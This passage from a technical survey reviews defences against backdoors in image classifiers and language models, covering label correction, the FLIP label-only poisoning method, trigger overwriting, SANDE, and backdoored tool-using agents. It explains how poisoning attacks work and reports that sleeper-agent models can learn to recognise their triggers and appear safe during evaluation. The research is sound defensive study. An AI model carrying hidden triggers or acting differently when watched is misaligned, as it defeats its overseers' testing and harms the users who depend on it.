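Per-class results exist for a few other repairs. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* compares results for each class with those of a clean model on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and finds only minor decreases. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* compares results for each class with those of the model before the repair. It also cites Wei and colleagues, who added a step to restore the target class because backdoor unlearning had harmed it disproportionately.

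None of these studies tests label correction. The papers on AIBD and Burn report only overall accuracy, so there is no direct evidence on whether their labels damage particular classes.

### Reducing the damage

Flagging fewer images is the simplest remedy. In Burn's ablation, halving the number of relabelled images raised accuracy by about one point but more than doubled the ASR. For AIBD, lowering q helps only until q reaches the poisoning rate.

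A defender could also drop doubtful labels after the relabelling. In Oyen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with 40% of labels moved to one similar class, CleanLab kept accuracy at 83.39%, compared with 77.77% and 57.42% for two methods that train on all the images. Co-Teaching, which skips the images with the highest loss during training, reached only 67.79%, so dropping images is not always better than keeping them. On the synthetic data, CleanLab helped when 10% of labels were wrong but had little effect at higher levels. In five dimensions, it was sometimes worse than no treatment against noise that depended on the image, which is the kind of noise that adversarial labels produce.

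Doubtful labels can also be hard to find. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* measures detection by AUC, the probability that a wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. For errors between related classes, ranking by training loss scored 0.809 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.590 on CIFAR-100. The paper's own label-swap method scored 0.992 and 0.935 respectively, so it is a better candidate for checking a relabelled dataset, though the test didn't include adversarial labels.

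Another remedy is soft labels, like those of Huo and Wolter. In the earlier example where a similar class scores highest, the perturbed horse scores 7 for airplane, 6 for horse and 7.2 for deer. The adversarial label is "deer", which is wrong. If the defender removes "airplane" and turns the other two scores into probabilities, the label becomes 77% deer and 23% horse, so it is partly correct. The defender has to remove "airplane", the old label, because keeping it would preserve part of the link between the trigger and the target class.

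The closest evidence comes from MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and of their labels. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels moved to one similar class, MixUp reached 90.62% accuracy and CleanLab 88.41%. At 40%, MixUp fell to 77.77%, below CleanLab's 83.39%. AIBD's 7.3% is closer to the 20% level, but Oyen and colleagues had no triggers in their data, and blending would also spread a faint copy of the trigger square to other images.

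A confidence threshold would apply a new label only when its score is clearly higher than the alternatives. The new label's lead over the next class, excluding the old label, is more informative than its lead over the old label, which is no use because AIBD stops the perturbation as soon as the prediction changes. In the example above, the wrong label, "deer", leads "horse" by 1.2. When the perturbation only lowers the airplane score, "horse" leads "deer" by 2. A threshold of 1.5 would therefore reject "deer" in the first case and accept "horse", the correct label, in the second.

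But the threshold wouldn't protect clean images. An unstamped horse that scores 6 for horse, 4 for deer and 1 for airplane is relabelled "deer", and the lead of 3 over "airplane" easily passes the threshold. The confidence indicates which class comes next, not whether the original label was wrong. A strict threshold can also leave the attack in place, as probably happened with the nearest-neighbour relabelling by Wang and colleagues.

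Suspect samples that are actually clean can keep their correct labels only if the relabeling method can assign the same label again. NAB's separate model can do this, and so can the model that Li and colleagues trained on the unflagged data. At least half of Li and colleagues' 10,000 suspects were clean, but relabeling with their model gave an accuracy less than one point higher than using random labels.

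## When the suspect's label is already right, or its image is untouched

Label correction is designed for samples that combine a trigger with a wrong label. Clean-label attacks use correctly labeled samples, so there is nothing to correct. Label-only attacks assign wrong labels without changing the images, so no training image contains the trigger.

### Triggered images with correct labels

Stamping the white square on airplanes without changing their labels is usually a weak attack. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) tested this kind of attack on CIFAR-10. Even with 25% of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for only one class. The network can already recognise such images without the trigger, so learning the trigger does little to reduce its training loss.

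They solve this by making the images harder for a network to recognise. They perturb each airplane with PGD against a separately trained network, then add the trigger. A person still sees an airplane, but the trigger is now the easiest way for the network to fit the label. Su and colleagues include this attack, under the name CL, in their tests of Burn.

*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports attack success rates of 90% to 93% on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a negligible effect on the target class's accuracy. So if accuracy on that class is poor after a repair, the repair is the likely cause.

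Suppose an infected model gives an unstamped airplane a score of 6 for airplane and 4 for bird, and the square adds 10 to the airplane score. Airplane then leads bird by 12, compared with a lead of only 5 for the stamped horse in the earlier example. If each PGD step lowers the airplane score by 1, ten steps cancel the square's effect, but the model still predicts "airplane". PGD continues until "bird" has the higher score, so the adversarial label is wrong.

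Now suppose the attacker stamps 500 of the 5,000 airplanes and the defender finds all of them:

| Treatment of the 500 | Images with the square | Of these, labelled "airplane" | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class as label | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Adversarial labels | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong label breaks the link between the square and "airplane", which the correct label leaves intact, so adversarial labels should lower the attack success rate here too.

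However, the new labels may create a new shortcut. In a dirty-label attack, the stamped images show nine different classes, so their new labels are spread out. Here the stamped images all show airplanes, and many of the new labels may be "bird". The model would then associate the square with "bird" and might classify a stamped horse as a bird, even though the ASR would still be close to zero.

The network would also do worse on the target class. It might misclassify only stamped airplanes if it still detects the square, but otherwise a tenth of the class has wrong labels. The ASR usually excludes the target class, so it wouldn't measure either kind of damage.

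Deletion is the better treatment in this case. It removes 500 useful pictures but adds no false labels. Semi-supervised training is risky because the network will probably label an unlabelled stamped airplane "airplane", which restores the link between the stamp and that label.

### How AIBD and Burn tested SIG and CL

SIG and CL are usually clean-label attacks with low poisoning rates. *Wicked Oddities* (2024), for example, runs SIG on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the target class poisoned, which is 500 images or 1% of the dataset. But Yin et al. and Su et al. both give a poisoning rate of 10% of the whole dataset, which on CIFAR-10 is every image of the target class.

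Yin and colleagues' paper on AIBD doesn't state which labels the SIG images had, but the adversarial labels matched the true class too often for the attack to have been clean-label.

The reported accuracies also suggest that not every airplane in the dataset was poisoned. AIBD's search found 98.70% of the SIG images. If those images included every airplane, relabelling would leave only about 65 of them with the label "airplane", and the repaired model would fail on nearly all test airplanes. It would then need about 93% accuracy on the other nine classes to reach its reported 83.90%, but the same network averaged only 88.28% when trained on clean data. The detection rate may come from a run with less poison, but the infected model's accuracy is also hard to reconcile with a fully poisoned class. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned an entire class, their model failed on untriggered images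 of that class, whereas the model infected with SIG was still 85.75% accurate.

Yin and colleagues also describe backdoor attacks in general as adding mislabelled samples, so their SIG test almost certainly used false labels. The test shows that AIBD can handle a faint striped trigger, but it is not evidence about clean-label attacks.

Burn's configuration is harder to determine. Su and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues for the CL attack, take their training settings from the benchmark BackdoorBench, and report a default rate of 10%, with no separate rate for CL. One class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, so a clean-label attack at 10% is impossible on either. Su and colleagues must have used a lower rate or false labels on these datasets.

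Their distance measurements don't settle the question:

| Samples | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.571 | 0.261 | 0.472 |
| CL | 2.151 | 3.693 | 4.809 |

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, CL images were farther from the boundary than those of any other attack. This fits the example of the stamped airplane, whose content and trigger both favour the target class. But each poisoned average covers 1,000 samples, and CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, including test images, so at least 400 of the CL samples must have shown other classes. These were either training images with false labels or test images with the trigger added.

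The same ambiguity affects Su and colleagues' observation that adversarial labels return to the original class whatever the trigger. That observation can hold for CL only if the images came from other classes. If Burn's CL models did learn from correctly labelled images, a low ASR would show that wrong labels can break a clean-label backdoor, but not that the model could still recognise the target class after the repair.

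### FLIP, a backdoor planted through labels alone

In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) consider an attacker who supplies labels for images the developer already has, as a group of dishonest crowd workers could. Their attack, FLIP, changed 2% of CIFAR-10's labels and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.4%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The trigger was a faint wave pattern that appeared in none of the training images.

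FLIP has three steps. Suppose the attacker wants trucks with the trigger to be classified as deer:

1. The attacker privately trains "expert" models on a conventionally poisoned dataset, with the trigger on trucks labelled "deer", and saves the weights at many points during training.
2. The attacker then looks for labels that make clean images change a network's weights in the same way. These are soft labels, which give each image a score for every class.
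3. For each image, the attacker subtracts the score of the correct class from that of the best wrong class. The images with the largest differences get their best wrong class as their label.

In the second step, the attacker adjusts the soft labels to minimise

‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Here θ is a saved set of expert weights, θ′ is the result of one training step with the triggered images, and φ′ is the result of one step with the clean images and the soft labels. The ratio is 0 when both steps lead to the same weights and 1 when the second step doesn't change the weights.

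A linear classifier gives some intuition for why this can work. Training on an image labelled "deer" adds a multiple of that image to the deer weights. Some truck photographs happen to contain a faint trace of the wave pattern. If the attacker labels enough of them "deer", the traces add up in the deer weights, and the full trigger can later raise the deer score sharply. FLIP chooses images in a more complicated way. Jha and colleagues also tried picking the images that best matched the trigger, and that attack was clearly weaker.

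### Restoring a flipped label

FLIP may label a photograph of a truck "deer", but it leaves the image unaltered. Correcting every flipped label therefore restores the original clean dataset, and a network trained on it from scratch can't learn FLIP's backdoor.

An incomplete correction is less reassuring after FLIP. No truck in the training data has the trigger, so relabelling supplies no counterexamples like the stamped horse labelled "horse". The corrected trucks do little to counteract the remaining flipped labels because they contain at most faint traces of the pattern.

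A related problem is that fine-tuning on ordinary trucks hardly changes the weight that connects the wave-pattern detector to "deer", because those trucks barely activate the detector. A defender who has corrected the labels should therefore retrain from scratch.

AIBD and Burn would probably not find the flipped samples. A truck image with a flipped label has no trigger that would make its prediction hard to change, and a network that has memorised the false label may place the image close to the decision boundary. Burn could even select it for the trusted set. If either method did flag the image, its adversarial label might well be "truck", which is correct.

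### The feature space for checking labels

A more direct check is to compare an image's label with those of similar images. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested how much this check depends on the representation used to measure similarity. They attacked a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 by using FLIP to change 1,500 labels, or 3%. With trucks as the source class and deer as the target, the model classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer.

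Their basic test finds the k = 20 images with the most similar representations and computes

d(i) = (1/k) · (number of neighbours whose label differs from that of image i)

An image with 18 disagreeing neighbours scores 0.9. Dey and Islam kept the attack, the labels and the test fixed and changed only the network that computed the representations. For flips meant to turn dogs into cats, they measured:

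| Network | Labels it had learned from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | poisoned | 0.546 |
| DINOv2 | none | 0.967 |
| ResNet-32 | clean | 0.995 |

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used earlier for wrong labels, so 0.5 is chance. DINOv2 is a public network trained on images without labels, and Dey and Islam kept its weights frozen. The poisoned network fails because it has fitted the false labels, so its representations place the dogs with flipped labels among the cats. The clean-label network is a control, since a defender who had clean labels wouldn't need the test. It rules out the explanation that a ResNet-32 trained on labels has representations too poor for the test.

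Frozen features are not best for every test. Activation Clustering ignores the labels within a class and looks for a separate group of images. On the class labelled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned network's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's. The poisoned network can group the flipped images together because it has learned the backdoor, which the frozen network has not.

DINOv2's features also work well on this kind of image. A nearest-neighbour classifier using them reaches 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam warn that the features may not form such useful neighbourhoods for medical scans or satellite images, which they did not test.

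### Better detection and safer models

Dey and Islam deleted the suspect samples rather than relabeling them, then retrained the network from scratch. Their results are therefore evidence about finding flipped labels but not about correcting them.

Their best audit compares an image's representation f with the average representation μ of each class:

p(i) = (largest similarity of f to any class average) − (similarity of f to the average of its labelled class)

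A dog labelled "cat" with a similarity of 0.8 to the dog average and 0.6 to the cat average scores 0.2. A trimmed version recomputes each average without the 20% of images farthest from it. Deleting the highest-scoring images and retraining gave these averages over three runs, compared with SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend:

| Attack | Treatment | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | ASR |
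|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | Trimmed averages | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Trimmed averages | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

A clean model assigns 0.1% of triggered trucks to deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs to cat. The audit therefore removed the first backdoor but not the second. Dogs and cats are harder to separate than trucks and deer, so a dog labelled "cat" can have mostly cats as neighbours. Two other pairs of similar classes, car to truck and cat to dog, also kept an attack success rate of about 24%.

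A higher detection score didn't always lead to a safer model. The next table compares five checks on the dog-to-cat attack. Each used DINOv2 features and deleted 2,728 images. AUPRC averages the precision of the flagged set over different cut-offs, so it depends more on the top of the ranking, where the deletions happen.

| Check | AUROC | AUPRC | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
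| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| CleanLab | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed class averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

CleanLab had a higher AUROC than the trimmed averages but left an ASR 2.6 times as high. A detector with a high AUROC can still produce a poor selection of images to delete. With 48,500 correct labels and 1,500 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 3% flags 1,455 correctly labelled images, almost as many as there are mislabelled ones.

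Dey and Islam conclude more broadly that detection quality doesn't predict protection. Their evidence is strong for AUROC, but AUPRC did separate the two good checks from the three poor ones. It ranked checks in the wrong order only where the differences were smaller, such as the 2.7-point gap between the two class-average checks, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

Catching more flips did not clearly lower the ASR in a test where the attacker knew about the class-average check and chose flips to evade it. One audit caught 28.4% of the flips and another caught 45.0%, and the retrained models had ASRs of 24.17% and 22.20%. With only three runs, that difference could be chance. Both audits left more than half of the flips in the data, so catching far more of them, such as 95%, might still help.

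Dey and Islam name relabelling as one of the next things to try. A defender could replace a suspect's label with the class whose average is closest. DINOv2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests many of these labels would be right, though the suspects probably include the images it is most likely to misclassify. A wrongly flagged image could also keep its original label, if that class is the closest. The study covers only one dataset, one network, one working trigger and one number of flips, so even its deletion results need to be repeated in other settings.

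### When the type of attack is unknown

A developer can narrow down the type of attack by asking who controlled the images and who controlled the labels. Outside annotators who label the developer's own photographs can change only the labels, so FLIP is the main concern. If outsiders supply the images and the developer labels them, the risk is a clean-label attack, which Guo and colleagues define as one that leaves the labelling to the legitimate trainer. If the images and labels were both scraped, the data could contain any of the three types.

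In that case, the developer needs two checks. One compares the labels with a frozen network's features before training. In Dey and Islam's tests, computing those features took about 8% as long as training the classifier. The other looks for signs of a trigger in a model trained on the data, such as predictions that are unusually hard to change. The combination of results suggests a treatment:

| Label disagrees with the frozen features | Signs of a trigger | Likely explanation | Treatment |
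|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Dirty-label attack | Relabel using the frozen features |
| No | Yes | Clean-label attack, or an easy clean image | Delete |
| Yes | No | Flipped label or honest mistake | Restore the label, or delete if unsure |
| No | No | Probably clean | Keep |

None of these studies tests this combination, but it avoids relabelling a suspect whose label already looks right. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend layered defences, because many filters that work against reusable patches fail against other triggers.

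Either check can miss poisoned images. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) found that spectral signatures, a test for outliers in a network's representations, couldn't pick out the poisoned images in its clean-label attack. The label check can also fail on a dirty-label attack if a strong trigger dominates the frozen features, because the stamped images then become one another's neighbours.

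The developer should then retrain from scratch and test the whole procedure on data with a planted attack of each type. For the clean-label attack, the developer should include triggered images of the target class in the test and record every class the model predicts. Otherwise, a repair that makes the model classify airplanes with the trigger as birds would look like a success.

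## Replacing triggered answers in language models

A language model writes text instead of choosing a class. It produces its response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the response

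The loss for language models is the cross-entropy loss used for images, applied to each token. The "label" of a prompt is therefore a whole response, which can't be chosen from a short list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token responses.

Adversarial labels rely on a small set of classes, because an image pushed out of "airplane" can only move to one of nine others. Suppose an infected language model answers every triggered prompt with "You are stupid". A perturbation that changes the first token might turn "You" into "Your" or "What", and either could begin another insult. The nearest decision boundary only identifies the second most likely token, which is little help in finding the right answer.

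In language models, the equivalent of label correction is training on the triggered prompt with the response a clean model would give. A defender who knows the trigger can insert it into an ordinary prompt and keep the existing good answer. This is closer to stamping a reconstructed trigger on clean photographs than to AIBD. Because the answer is already correct, the hard part is finding the trigger rather than the label. People who download a model usually get only its weights, without the poisoned data that contained the trigger.

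### Overwriting a known trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call this repair overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). It minimises

L = −Σ log p(y | x with the trigger), summed over the repair examples

where y is the ordinary response to x. They prefer this to gradient ascent because a poisoned response may contain a useful answer after the malicious part. Raising the loss on the whole response would make the model unlearn both.

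The tests of OSFT used two openly released models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 4 billion. Each model was fine-tuned on Alpaca or OpenOrca, two collections of instructions with answers, after 5% of the examples had been poisoned. The trigger phrase "Current year 2023" made the model begin its response with "You are stupid". The repair used 10,000 examples.

### A learned stand-in for an unknown trigger

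The same study introduces a two-stage method, SANDE, for defenders who have seen the malicious response but don't know what triggers it. A language model turns each input token into a vector of numbers. SANDE puts a few extra vectors, called a parrot prompt, before ordinary prompts. These vectors don't have to correspond to real words.

1. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts the extra vectors until they make the model produce the malicious response.
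2. With the vectors frozen, training adjusts the model until it gives the ordinary response even when they are present.

A variant called SANDE-P needs only part of the malicious response, and the experiments used only the first token. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of triggered prompts whose responses contain the insult. The last column gives the average change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

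| Repair | Llama 2, Alpaca | Llama 2, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5, Alpaca | Qwen1.5, OpenOrca | MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 99.97% | 100.00% | 99.99% | |
| Clean examples only | 99.92% | 94.88% | 99.88% | 96.47% | +0.5 |
| OSFT | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.0 |
| SANDE | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.34% | 0.05% | −1.6 |
| SANDE-P | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.00% | −3.1 |

The stand-in removed the backdoor about as well as the real trigger did, but it reduced general ability more. OSFT can also harm general ability. When the repair examples came from Alpaca and the model had learned from OpenOrca, OSFT lowered Llama 2's MMLU score by 4.5 points and its scores on two sets of science questions by more than 7 points. Fine-tuning on the same examples without the trigger lowered none of the three scores by more than 2.2 points.

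This backdoor was also fairly easy to overwrite. The insult always came before a normal answer, so the repair only had to remove an opening phrase. Li, Chen and colleagues tried four other pairs of trigger and response, and the ASR after repair was at most 1.35%, but those responses were also short, fixed insults. The ASR doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the answer.

### Why the training prompts must reach the trigger

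A developer who knows neither the trigger nor the response might search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it on good responses to them. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors could survive this kind of adversarial training, as well as ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe during evaluation but kept the hidden behaviour.

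Suppose, for example, that the normal answer's score starts 5 points above the malicious answer's. The real trigger adds 10 points to the malicious answer's score, and a prompt that resembles the trigger adds 6, so the model misbehaves on both. If training weakens the trigger detector by a fifth, the similar prompt adds 4.8 points and the real trigger adds 8. The model now behaves well on every prompt the developer found, but the trigger still works. Training could also make the detector more selective, which would lower the 6 and leave the 10 unchanged.

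Prompts without the trigger help even less, because they barely affect the shortcut. Clean fine-tuning nevertheless removes some backdoors as a side effect. In tests by Li, Chen and colleagues, clean fine-tuning with repair examples from a different dataset than the model's own lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 2 to 5.66% and 1.15%, but left both Qwen1.5 models above 98%.

*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed backdoors, even though the data didn't directly overwrite the trigger. The paper notes that its backdoors were unlike anything in the harmless data, whereas those in *Sleeper Agents* resembled the safety training data, and that its measure of attack success was stricter. A model that still produced most of a long malicious sequence might therefore have counted as repaired.

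### The right trigger in the wrong prompts

Knowing the trigger isn't always enough. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested OSFT on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, using 100 Alpaca examples with the trigger inserted. One trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic" and the other was a phrase giving the current year. The ASRs after OSFT, calculated from the differences the paper reports, were:

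| Attacker's response | Gemma 3, word | Gemma 3, year | Qwen3, word | Qwen3, year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| A refusal to help | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A secret key inserted into code | 84.0% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 90.0% |

The third backdoor works only if the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. The poisoned training data included triggered prompts on other subjects with normal answers. The Alpaca examples cover general instructions, so few of them probably asked for code. For the rest, the infected model already gave a normal answer, so OSFT had nothing to correct.

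Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly and reduced the code attack's success rate to zero. But NEEDLE used coding prompts to locate the backdoor, while OSFT was given general ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that OSFT would fail with triggered coding prompts, and testing that would be the obvious next step.

### Removing one backdoor by training on another

A repair sometimes works on triggers that were absent from its training data. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models with eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The attacker's responses included switching to French or German, writing in capitals, and producing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB".

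Training on ordinary texts, with one backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of them and the original continuation kept, removed that backdoor. The training lasted 20 steps of 1,024 sequences, so only about 205 sequences contained the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either backdoor that changed letter case. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the attack success rates unchanged, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

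The two backdoors with fixed sentences largely survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these two may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. They also acknowledge that the model may have learned to ignore any sequence of three strange words, since all the triggers had that form. A trigger with another form might survive.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used more varied triggers. Their agents, language models that act by calling software tools, were all built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. A trigger could be a city, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal style, and the attacker's action could be deleting files or transferring money. The defender, who knows nothing about the original backdoor, plants a second one with a known trigger, then removes the second one by training the agent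 on tasks that contain the known trigger, paired with harmless responses.

The defender successfully planted the second backdoor in 100 of 115 experiments. That step alone erased the original backdoor in 56 of the 100, and left it fully working in 15 and partly working in 10. In the other 19, the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. In 8 of these 19, the original trigger caused the action the defender had planted at least half the time.

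Removing the planted backdoor then helped remove the original one. When the model learned to just complete the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it learned to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These results may somewhat overstate the effect, because the runs lean towards original backdoors that the planting step had already weakened.

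An attacker can also plant several backdoors in one model. In models with two to four, adding a new defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Training directly against one known trigger brought the success rate of the other backdoors below 5% in 52 of the 60 measurements. But in one model, after a backdoor triggered by an internet address was removed, a French-language trigger for transferring money still worked 100% of the time.

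### Hidden states after the repair

Two of these studies also looked inside models after this kind of repair. Bouger and colleagues measured how far each component's activations moved during a removal, on texts ending in a given trigger. They then compared two removals, i and j, with

CASD = Σ |dᵢ − dⱼ|, summed over the components

where d is a component's average movement. Suppose removing the French backdoor directly moves two components by 0.30 and 0.10. If removing the German one moves them by 0.25 and 0.05, the distance is 0.10. If removing "BOB" moves them by only 0.02 and 0.01, the distance is 0.37.

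Removals with a smaller distance tended to leave a lower attack success rate (ASR). The average rank correlation was between 0.875 and 0.945 in four models, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. This is good evidence that successful removals change similar parts of the network, but a small distance doesn't show that the trigger is gone, because the reference is a repaired model rather than one that never had a backdoor. The measure also ignores direction, so two removals could move a component equally far in opposite directions and have a distance of zero.

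Huang and colleagues used a method called J-lens, which estimates which output tokens an intermediate representation favours. In the one repaired model they illustrate, an internet address had originally triggered a money transfer. After the repair, the model responded normally to that address and ordinary tokens dominated the final layers, but tokens related to the trigger still ranked in the top ten at some layers.

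This suggests that part of the backdoor survived. However, before the repair, similar tokens were also prominent when the address was harmless and the backdoor stayed inactive. The tokens may therefore come from checking addresses in general rather than from recognizing this one. Running the repaired model on a harmless address would help distinguish the two explanations.

Their outputs give clearer evidence that a model can recognise a trigger without carrying out the backdoor's action. Models that learned to announce the trigger and refuse still recognised the defender's trigger every time, but no longer carried out its action. They were trained to respond this way, so the result doesn't show how often it happens unintentionally. The 19 redirected backdoors are more worrying, because a test for only the original action would have counted them as removed. Chapagain and colleagues report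 a similar problem with gradient ascent, which often leaves the trigger active with a different target.

### Which findings carry over from images

In language models, as in image classifiers, training on a small number of triggered inputs with correct outputs can overwrite a shortcut that training on clean data leaves in place. The OSFT test used 100 prompts, and the removal experiments used 205 sequences. Similarly, 30 relabelled images were enough in Burn's tests, where the repair data also contained no poisoned examples.

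In language models too, removing a backdoor can damage legitimate behaviour close to the attacker's chosen output. When OSFT removed the backdoor that made models refuse ordinary requests, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful response rose by about 12 to 19 percentage points. Learning not to refuse after the trigger seems to have weakened proper refusals too. Kim and colleagues found that the activation direction for this backdoor overlapped strongly with those for refusing harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 in Gemma 3 and 0.86 in Qwen3.

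These studies repaired trained models with clean examples. None searched a poisoned text dataset for suspect samples, replaced their responses and retrained on the result. The studies therefore provide no evidence about missed samples, false positives or wrong replacement answers, which caused much of the trouble with images. If a defender asked another model to write the replacements, that model could introduce factual errors that the attack success rate would not measure.

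It is also unclear how easily an attacker could restore an overwritten backdoor. Kim and colleagues leave relearning after a repair to future work, and Li, Chen and colleagues report only attack success rate and general ability. The tests of response replacement used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a much larger model would forget a trigger or learn to distinguish it from the repair prompts.
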